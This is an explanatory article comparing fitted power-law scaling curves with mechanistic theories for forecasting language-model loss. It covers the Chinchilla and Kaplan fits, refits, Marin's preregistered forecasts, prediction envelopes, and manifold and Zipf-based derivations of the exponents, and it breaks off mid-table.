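# Mechanistic models of training versus fitted power laws for predicting the effects of scale

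## Scaling laws, fitted curves and mechanistic models

A neural scaling law relates a neural network's performance to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, average error falls along a smooth curve as any of these three resources grows, steeply at first and then more slowly. Developers rely on this pattern because large training runs are expensive. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual cost in the tens of millions of dollars, with up to months of computing time. Developers therefore first train a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models that share a common recipe, then fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how well a larger model will perform.

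A fitted curve takes its constants only from the measured errors of smaller training runs. A mechanistic model is a theory that derives some part of the curve from properties of the data, the network's architecture, or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training). Both can produce a forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet, and the two forecasts may differ.

### Tokens and loss

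A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the optimiser then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did.

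The loss is the average error of those predictions on unseen text. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A token given a probability of 50% has an error of 0.69, and one given 1% has an error of 4.6. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, which is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 1.94 nats means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Losses per token are comparable only between models that share a tokenizer, because different tokenizers split the same text differently.

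No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could reasonably end the sentence "She opened the door and saw a", and even a perfect predictor can only assign each its correct probability. The part of the loss that no amount of scale removes is called the irreducible loss, written E or L0, and the rest is the reducible loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues interpret the irreducible loss as the entropy of the data, or its inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss as the gap between the true distribution of the data and the model's distribution. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. Researchers cannot measure E directly, so they have to fit it along with the curve's other constants. This is hard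 for language, and Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate even with the losses of the largest language models of 2020.

### The standard formula

A quantity follows a power law when it falls in proportion to some power of another quantity, as in y = A/x^α. The exponent α sets how fast y falls, and the coefficient A sets its height. Doubling x always divides y by 2^α, so the curve is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. In language models, the reducible loss follows a power law, but only over a range. With very little data, the model can only guess, and its loss stays high and flat. The total loss flattens again at large amounts of data, as it approaches the irreducible loss E.

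The form that most of the field now uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The second term is the penalty for the network's finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training on a finite sample of text. When N is very large, the second term is close to zero and only more data can lower the loss much further, so the run is data-limited.

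Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the fitted formula gives a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.16. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible.

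Exponents from different papers must be compared with care, because they depend on whether the fit separates out an irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss as a power law, without an irreducible term, and found an exponent of 0.076 for model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.34 for the same kind of network, but their exponent applies only to the loss that remains after subtracting the irreducible part, E. A power law fitted to the total loss must be shallow because most of that loss barely changes with scale.

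### Splitting a compute budget

Compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count for six model sizes and found that the two differed by at most about 10%.

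With C fixed, a larger model means fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training uses the split between N and D that minimizes the loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this point, a slightly larger model would lower the first penalty by as much as having fewer tokens would raise the second. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both N and D grow roughly as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this result in the same way. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

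Many developers now depart from the rule on purpose. A small model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training one on far more tokens than the rule prescribes. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Forecasting such a model's loss requires the formula in both N and D. For compute-optimal models, C alone is enough, because the reducible loss is a power law in C with exponent αβ/(α+β).

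### What a small error in the exponent does

The constants fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues put that compute exponent at about 0.15. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) derives one sixth, or about 0.17, from theory, and the difference looks like rounding error.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) inverts the power law to show that halving the reducible loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α), where α is the scaling exponent. That factor is about 102 for an exponent of 0.15 and about 59 for 0.17. If two forecasters start from the same run and agree on the irreducible loss E, but one uses 0.15 and the other 0.17, they predict that at 1,000 times the compute the reducible loss will be about 35% and 31% of its starting value, respectively.

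| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Reducible loss after 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 102 times | 0.355 of its starting value |
| 0.17 | about 59 times | 0.309 of its starting value |

If we start from Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.25, the two forecasts for the total loss are 1.78 and 1.77, which would be hard to tell apart on a graph of total loss. But on the 0.15 curve, reaching the lower forecast takes about 2,500 times the original compute budget instead of 1,000 times.

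A coefficient that is 10% too high makes the predicted reducible loss 10% too high at every scale. This is equivalent to nearly a factor of two in compute, but the percentage error doesn't grow as the extrapolation gets longer, whereas the error from a wrong exponent compounds with every further doubling of scale.

The example is also easier than a real fit, because it holds E fixed. A forecaster has to estimate E along with the other constants, and a change in one can offset a change in another. Near Chinchilla's loss, raising E by 0.03 and the exponent from 0.15 to 0.17 changes neither the height nor the slope of the curve, so runs close to that point could hardly distinguish the two versions. Exponents differ by more than this between fits. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) is a replication that refitted the standard formula to data partly reconstructed from the original study. According to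 Liu and Gore, it put the data exponent at 0.37, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had 0.28. The prediction envelope is the range of predictions that curves with about equally good fits make at some larger scale.

### Why forecasters want a theory

A fitted curve describes the range of scales it was fitted to. A forecaster cannot tell from the fit where the straight line ends, whereas a theory that derives the line from its causes should also imply when it bends. Kaplan and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020. Extended far enough, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed, so at least one of the laws had to fail. They estimated that the two crossed at around a trillion parameters, but small changes in the exponents moved the estimate by an order of magnitude in either direction. They hoped for a theory that would explain the regularities of the whole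 from its small parts, a "statistical mechanics" beneath the "thermodynamics" they had observed.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which began as regularities in measurements and were explained later. The precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't show when an explanation of scaling laws might come.

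### What a mechanistic model might supply

Theories of scaling differ a great deal in how much of the curve they try to derive. The least ambitious derive only its form and leave every constant to a fit. The standard formula is of this kind. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained its three terms by splitting the loss into the error of an ideal predictor, the extra error of the best possible network of size N, and the extra error from training that network for a limited time on limited data. This theory got the form of the curve about right, but classical results suggested that both exponents might be near one half, and the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. A forecast using exponents of one half would have been badly wrong, because halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute with those exponents and about 90 times with the fitted ones.

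Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, derived an alternative to the standard loss formula from a simplified model of how the optimiser works. They fitted its constants to small runs, as usual, and it predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of those runs more accurately than the standard formula did.

A theory that fixes α and β in advance leaves three constants to estimate instead of five and removes the trade-off between E and the exponent described above. Experiments can also refute the exponents it predicts. Simon and colleagues call predicting exponents from first principles a decisive test of any theory of scaling, and they judge that no framework yet passes it robustly across realistic settings.

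The coefficients are harder to predict because they depend on the details of the training setup. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that theirs depended on the vocabulary and tokenizer and so had no fundamental meaning. A theory of the coefficients would have to calculate them from the tokenizer, the mixture of texts, the architecture and the optimiser settings. Liu and Gore argue that researchers should now work on such a theory, since the coefficients determine the best shape for a network and the best ratio of tokens to parameters. For now, they fit both the coefficients and E to data.

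The most ambitious target is the whole loss curve during training. The standard formula gives one loss value per finished run, on the assumption that the developer chose a sensible schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the network. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model was noticeably worse when the schedule was set for a run more than 25% longer than the real one. A theory of the whole curve would take the schedule as an input and predict the loss at every point.

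These achievements do not come strictly in order, and a model of the whole training curve may still contain several fitted constants. Only a model that supplied the exponents, the coefficients and the irreducible loss could completely replace a fit. A model that supplied only some of them would still need a scaling ladder, though perhaps a shorter one.

### Two camps

Most of the theoretical work concerns exponents, and Liu and Gore divide it into two views. The older and more common view is that the exponents come from the data. Language contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. If the frequency or importance of these patterns follows a power law, and a model learns the important ones first, the loss will also follow a power law, with an exponent that depends on the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, for example, Cagnetta, Raventós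 and colleagues (2026) compute the data-limited exponent from measured statistics of text.

On the newer view, the exponents come from generic mechanisms common to nearly all current language models, such as the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and the data mainly affects the coefficients. Liu and Gore borrow a term from physics and say that models with different details but the same exponents form a universality class. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) gives some support to the idea that power laws need not come from the data. It reports scaling laws in networks trained on artificial sequences with no power law in their correlations.

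An account of scaling may also have to include the optimiser. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) compared five optimiser variants on a simplified regression problem that theorists often use as a stand-in for a neural network, and found that the scaling exponent changed with the optimiser. They leave open whether the same happens when large language models are trained.

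## The fitted curve: how well it extrapolates and how far equally good fits disagree

A theory of scaling has to forecast better than a curve fitted to a scaling ladder, or provide something the fit lacks. Fitting the curve takes more judgment than one might expect from a formula with five constants.

### Fitting the curve

Most forecasters follow a procedure from Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Approach 3 because it was the third of three methods in their paper. The forecaster starts with a table of finished runs, which lists each model's size N, its training tokens D and its final loss. For any trial values of E, A, B, α and β, the formula predicts a loss for every run. The log residual compares that prediction with the measurement:

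z = ln(predicted loss) − ln(measured loss)

A residual of 0.01 means that the formula is about 1% too high, whether the run's loss is 4 or 2.

The Huber loss turns each residual z into a penalty, which is z²/2 when |z| is at most δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) when it is larger. δ is usually 0.001, so misses of up to about 0.1% count by their square. Larger misses count roughly in proportion to their size, so a few failed runs can't dominate the fit. The average penalty over all runs is the fitting loss, which measures how badly the curve fits the ladder and is different from the language model's own loss.

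The forecaster then looks for the constants with the lowest fitting loss. The fitting loss has many local minima, where every small change to the constants makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere, so forecasters usually start the search from many points. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each for ln E, α and β and six each for ln A and ln B. From each point, an optimiser called L-BFGS uses the slope and an estimate of the curvature to reduce the fitting loss until it stops improving. The forecaster keeps the best result and puts the target model's N and D into the formula.

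*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how difficult the search can be, using noise-free artificial data and squared errors in place of the Huber loss. The error surface was about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times more sharply curved in its steepest direction than in its flattest. The steep directions mostly involved the exponents, while the flattest lay almost entirely along A and B. An optimiser can therefore settle the exponents and stop before it has found the right coefficients. The paper's alternative method searches only over α and β and solves for E, A and B by linear regression at each step, which reduces the ratio to about 11. But this method doesn't work with the log-residual Huber loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report from informal experience that the log-residual version extrapolates better.

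### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent near 0.5, so model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used similar training compute, and the field adopted the newer rule.

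In 2024, Porian and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's study counted operations, how long its warm-up lasted (the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from near zero), and optimiser settings that should have changed with model size. Kaplan's count left out the network's output layer, which takes a large share of the computation in a small model and very little in a large one. A warm-up of fixed length also takes up more of a short run than of a long one. These errors were therefore largest for small models and short runs, which changed the slope of the fitted line and hence its exponent.

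Kaplan and colleagues also left the irreducible loss out of their fit. This omission in effect multiplies the exponent by the reducible share of the loss. Near Chinchilla's scale that share is about 13%, so a compute exponent of 0.15 would look like 0.02. The effect is weaker for smaller models, because more of their loss is reducible, but Barkeshli and colleagues found that the omission can still understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

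### The errors in Chinchilla's own fit

Chinchilla's fit also had problems. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication by four researchers at Epoch AI, repeated the Approach 3 fit and got rather different constants. The researchers recovered 240 of the original study's 400 or more runs from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its point, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

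| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Some of the poor fit was due to rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a data exponent of 0.2849 but printed it as 0.28. The rounded value makes the data penalty about 13% too high for a run of 100 billion tokens, and raises it from 0.14 to 0.16 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

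The other cause was that the optimiser stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalties over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the optimiser met its stopping rule before it reached the minimum. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

Early stopping also explains why the original study's confidence intervals were so narrow. They came from refitting the curve to many random resamples of the training runs, a method called bootstrapping. Each refit stopped close to where it had started, so nearly all the refits agreed. The 2022 paper put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. The replication's estimate was 0.513, with an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. By the replication's calculation, an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

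The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained with 20, which the paper's other two methods supported. The refitted constants also give about 20.

The two sets of constants also give different forecasts. For Chinchilla, the original fit (without rounding) predicts a loss of 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97. With 1,000 times the compute, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, they predict 1.77 and 1.86. The refit's irreducible loss is 1.82, so under the refit no model could reach the original forecast of 1.77 at any scale.

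### Biased parabolas, and a ratio that survives them

Many developers avoid the five-constant fit by using Hoffmann and colleagues' second method, Approach 2. They choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one, with fewer tokens for the larger models. The losses at one budget form an IsoFLOP curve, which is lowest at the best model size. They fit a parabola to each curve, then fit a power law to the parabolas' minima.

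However, an IsoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola. When α and β differ, the curve rises faster on one side than the other, so the fitted parabola's minimum falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, with model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the optimum. Fitting parabolas to these losses recovered the exponent exactly but recommended 5.1% too few tokens at 10²⁴ operations. On a more lopsided surface, with one exponent three times the other, the shortfall was 23%.

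The fit also depends on which model sizes a developer trains at each compute budget. If the sampled sizes miss the optimum by the same factor at every budget, only the coefficient is wrong, but if that factor grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this growing error in published IsoFLOP curves from Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

For Llama 3, they extracted the data points from Meta's paper and compared both methods at the budget of the 405-billion-parameter model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. If the direct fit is right, using the higher count would waste about 6.5% of the budget, a loss they valued at $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). After they removed badly centred and nearly flat curves, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

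An error of 60% in the number of tokens wastes so little compute because the loss changes slowly near the optimum. This also helps explain why Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its published constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper's parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, and that the choice made little difference to the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. The result also withstood most large distortions that they deliberately introduced into the counts. The exceptions were adding a constant to every count and adding an error that changed systematically with model size, either of which could make the best ratio change with compute.

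This defends the 20-to-1 rule well but gives less support to forecasts of the loss itself. The best ratio depends only on where the minimum lies, while a forecast also needs E and both coefficients.

### Forecasts made in advance

The best test of a fitted curve is a forecast published before the target run finishes. Marin, an open project to develop language models at the non-profit Open Athena, has made several such forecasts. Its 2026 Delphi suite is a set of models trained with one recipe, on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The recipe sets the model's shape and learning rate for each budget, which should prevent much of the scale-dependent mistuning that Porian and colleagues found in the older work.

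The ladder has 81 runs at seven compute budgets, the largest being 3.64 × 10²⁰ operations. The target was a model with 25 billion parameters, trained with 10²³ operations, about 300 times the compute of the largest runs in the ladder. All the ladder's runs together used a good deal more than one three-hundredth of the target's compute. The target was trained on 628 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. According to the model card for one of the smaller runs, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the preregistered forecast of the target's final loss was within 0.2%.

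Measuring a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss can make the forecast look better than it is, because most of the loss is irreducible and easy to predict. This is still the usual measure. MIT News describes a study in which researchers fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 existing models and scored each law by the gap between predicted and observed loss, as a fraction of the loss. With Chinchilla's constants, an error of 0.2% in the total loss is about 1.5% of the reducible loss, equivalent to about 11% in compute, which is still an excellent result. An error of 1% in the total loss is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in compute.

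For its next, harder test, Marin preregistered the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, a type of network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and its training also used about 10²³ operations. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) gives the forecast as 2.252. The final loss was lower, which is better for the model but still a forecasting error. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) puts the error at less than 1%.

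A run with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion tokens began in August 2026, using about 25 times the compute of Delphi's largest run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the team had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark. Hall wrote in early September that the run was matching its predictions so far, and it finished pretraining on November 5. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) marks a data-mix update, a second data phase and two context-length extensions on the training curve. Each can change the training loss independently of scale, so a score on a fixed benchmark is a better target for a forecast.

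### Curves that fit equally well

Marin's results show that a fitted curve can predict accurately far beyond the data it was fitted to. Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how many other curves would have fitted the same data just as well. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when many different models explain one set of observations about equally well.

Their first example uses artificial data. They generated a loss for each of ten compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, using a power law whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then added 2% random noise and fitted a curve with three constants, E + A/C^α. Two fits, each started near the constants of a different piece of the power law, had fitting losses less than 0.12% apart and within 1% of the best possible value. At 300 times the largest budget, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in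 the compute needed to reach the same loss. Among all fits within 1% of the optimum, the predicted loss at that scale ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

A forecaster can't distinguish two such fits using ten noisy measurements, and the standard procedure would produce only one of them. But Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the bend so that several curves would fit well, so the example shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. To investigate how common it is, they turned to four real ladders.

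| Ladder | Runs in the fit | Smallest and largest compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's runs on the DCLM dataset | 149 | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ to 3.83 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ to 1.0 × 10²² |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ to 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.28 × 10¹⁸ to 3.64 × 10²⁰ |

They fitted the five-constant formula to each ladder with the standard procedure, using 3,125 starting points, which is close to the usual number. They then searched for other constants with a fitting loss at least as low, and chose the two curves with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the ladder's largest budget, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Since all of these curves fit at least as well as the standard one, the fitting loss gives no reason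 to prefer the standard forecast.

Some of this width comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, and a worse fit lets more alternative curves count as equally good. Denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the envelopes, but not reliably. On Llama 3, a grid of 32 points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei define the fitting loss as an average and use the optimiser's default stopping rule, so the early stopping that spoiled Chinchilla's original fit may account for part of the excess loss. The artificial example shows that equally good fits can still disagree after nearly perfect optimisation, but how much they would disagree on the four real ladders is unknown.

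### Ruling out whole regions of constants

Mlodozeniec and Frei check how close a fit is to the best possible one using branch and bound, an established technique that eliminates whole ranges of constants at once. They first rewrite the formula in terms of each run's size and data relative to the smallest in the ladder. In this form, raising any constant never lowers a run's predicted loss.

A box is a set of ranges, one for each constant. Setting every constant to the bottom of its range gives the lowest loss that any curve in the box can predict for a given run, and setting every constant to the top gives the highest. If the measured loss lies outside those limits, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer limit. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss of any curve in the box.

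If the floor is above the lowest fitting loss found so far, the algorithm discards the box because it can't contain a better fit. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test, and the floors become more accurate as the boxes shrink. The search ends when the lowest loss found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining floor. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest predictions among all near-optimal curves, which gives a mathematically guaranteed prediction envelope.

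The worst-case running time for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of constants. For the artificial example, with three constants, computing each end of the range took under a minute. With five constants and tolerances tight enough to be useful, computing the envelope needed more computing time than the authors had. They could certify how good the fits to the real ladders were, but the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary local search with 20 starting points. Every curve counted in that search meets the standard of fit, but the search can miss more extreme ones, so the true envelopes for the same standard are at least as wide.

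The analysis also treats each measured loss as exact. Each point in the ladders comes from a single run, whose random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Different seeds would give slightly different losses, and therefore a different best fit and envelope.

All the curves in an envelope also share one formula, and a different formula could give forecasts outside it. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the standard formula with a sixth constant, an exponent applied to the sum of the size and data terms. When both formulas were fitted to all the runs of Farseer, a published ladder, the new one reduced the error on the most distant predictions by only about 6%. When they were fitted to an L-shaped subset of those runs, the standard formula's error was about six times the new one's. The choice of formula thus matters much more when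 a ladder has few runs.

### How one ladder can give an accurate forecast and a wide envelope

Marin's forecast from the Delphi ladder was within 0.2% of the actual loss, while Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves for the same 81 runs that differ at least 14-fold in compute when extrapolated about as far. The two results are compatible, but they are hard to compare directly because one is measured in loss and the other in compute. With Chinchilla's constants, a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to roughly 4 to 6% of the total loss, so the forecast's error was much smaller than the spread between the curves.

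Mlodozeniec and Frei searched deliberately for the highest and lowest predictions, so their envelope doesn't show which curves between those extremes are likely. Marin had no reason to pick an extreme curve, and a forecast from the middle can be very accurate even when the extremes are far away. A Bayesian interval would weight the curves by their plausibility and could be much narrower. The envelope also applies only to the five-constant formula as Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted it, and Marin may have used a different law for its forecast.

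Forecasters also have knowledge that the ladder doesn't provide. The standard search allows exponents from 0 to 2, and a curve with an unusual exponent may fit 81 runs well, but someone who has seen many other language models would dismiss it. This judgment may be part of why experienced teams forecast better than their envelopes would imply, though nobody has measured how much it contributes.

A single accurate forecast is weak evidence about the next one. A curve picked at random from a wide envelope would sometimes land within 0.2% by luck. Marin's preregistration makes its record more convincing, because the team couldn't choose the curve after seeing the result or quietly drop a failure. The mixture-of-experts run was a second, less accurate success. But both forecasts come from one team with carefully controlled recipes, and two or three large runs are too few to show how often such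 forecasts fail. Delphi does include runs with several random seeds at its largest budgets, which makes it possible to separate forecasting error from ordinary variation between runs.

A theory would struggle to beat the fit's 0.2% error at 300 times the compute, especially since the fit achieves it without explaining anything about language or networks. A theory could more easily improve on the fit by narrowing the envelope of equally good curves. If it could justify a narrow range for α and β, a forecaster could discard every curve outside that range, including curves that no measurement on the ladder can exclude. This would narrow the envelope even if the theory were wrong, so the exponents need support from evidence outside the ladder.

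## Exponents derived from the shape and quality of the data

The two oldest theories derive the exponents from properties of the data. One is based on the number of independent ways the data can vary, and the other on how much more often some facts and skills occur than others.

### Smooth functions on a data manifold

The intrinsic dimension, d, of a surface, or manifold, is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, keeping only the features that matter for its task. In their account, a larger network divides the same manifold into smaller regions.

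To derive the exponent, suppose that the network has to approximate a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Cutting the cube into cells with sides of length s gives s^(−d) cells. If each cell uses up a fixed number of parameters, the number of parameters N is proportional to s^(−d). Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces. Within a cell, a linear piece can match the height and slope of a smooth function but not its curvature, so it misses by an amount proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, and so is the reducible part of the cross-entropy loss, which for small errors behaves like a squared error. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d),

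reducible loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The parameter exponent is therefore 4/d. The loss falls slowly when the dimension d is large, because halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters.

4/d is a minimum for the exponent. If the function is a sum of two parts that depend on separate inputs, a network can learn each part on its own, and the exponent depends on the larger of the two parts' input dimensions instead of their total.

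Testing the formula requires measuring d independently of the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan treated each input's activations in a network's last hidden layer (the list of numbers the layer computes for that input) as a point in space. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional manifold, a share 2^(−d) of the points should have a ratio above 2, which is half of them in one dimension but only about one in a thousand in ten. They estimated d from the observed ratios. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but above that it usually underestimates d.

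The formula fit artificial data well. Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. The measured dimension was close to 4/α throughout, where α is the parameter exponent. For one teacher with six inputs, the measured dimension was 5.3 and 4/α was 4.9. When they added teachers with three and six inputs, the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the larger dimension still determined the exponent, as predicted. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, also agreed well with the formula.

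Language models did not match the predicted exponent of 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which would give an exponent of 0.044 or less. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.076, and several million times as many with 0.044. The measurement is consistent with 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, but Sharma and Kaplan acknowledged that an equality would have been more exciting, and they did not know what caused the gap.

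The gap is also wider than it seemed in 2020. The derivation applies to the reducible loss, whereas 0.076 comes from a fit to the total loss. The 2024 refit of Chinchilla's data gives an exponent of about 0.35 for the reducible loss, which implies a dimension of about 12. If the true dimension is 90 or more, the formula gives a forecaster only a minimum exponent of 0.044 or lower, which would rule out very few of the curves in a prediction envelope.

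It is also unclear whether text has a single intrinsic dimension. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of about 7 when they took all their points from one passage of 1,024 tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more basic objection that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

### Common facts first

The second theory treats knowledge as a list of separate facts rather than a smooth surface. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a learner that only memorizes. Each training example contains one fact, and the learner answers a test question correctly if it has seen the relevant fact at least once.

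Suppose that the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−a), where the constant a is called the tail index. Word frequencies follow a pattern of this kind, known as Zipf's law. If the list of facts is infinite, a must be above 1 for the frequencies to add up to 1. The closer a is to 1, the larger the share of the data that consists of rare facts.

The data exponent follows in three steps, which Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, prove in detail:

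1. If fact k has frequency p, the probability that it is missing from D examples is (1 − p)^D, or approximately e^(−Dp). This is close to 0 when Dp is much larger than 1, and close to 1 when Dp is much smaller than 1.
2. The boundary between known and unknown facts therefore lies near the rank K at which Dp is about 1. Since p is proportional to K^(−a) at that rank, K grows as D^(1/a).
3. The remaining error is the combined frequency of all the facts beyond K. Adding up k^(−a) from K onwards gives roughly K^(−(a−1))/(a−1). Substituting D^(1/a) for K gives

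unlearned share ∝ D^(−(a−1)/a)

With a tail index of 1.5, for example, the exponent is one third. Given eight times the data, the learner then acquires four times as many facts and halves its error. Zou and colleagues also prove that requiring the learner to see each fact m times instead of once changes only the coefficient, not the exponent.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea from facts to skills and from data to model size. They proposed that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible units, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N. Its reducible loss then falls as N^(−(a−1)), by the third step above, so one tail index determines the exponents for both data and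 model size.

They tested this on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a Zipf-like distribution. Each puzzle asked whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally the common ones before the rare ones, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly along the predicted power laws. A smooth scaling curve can therefore be the average of many skills that are each learned suddenly.

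### A check on synthetic data

Zou and colleagues tested the data exponent directly. They trained a two-layer network to output the same token it received, using a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens with Zipf frequencies. Learning one token does not help the network learn any other, so the data satisfied the theory's main assumption by construction. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and measured the slope for five tail indices.

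| Tail index | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
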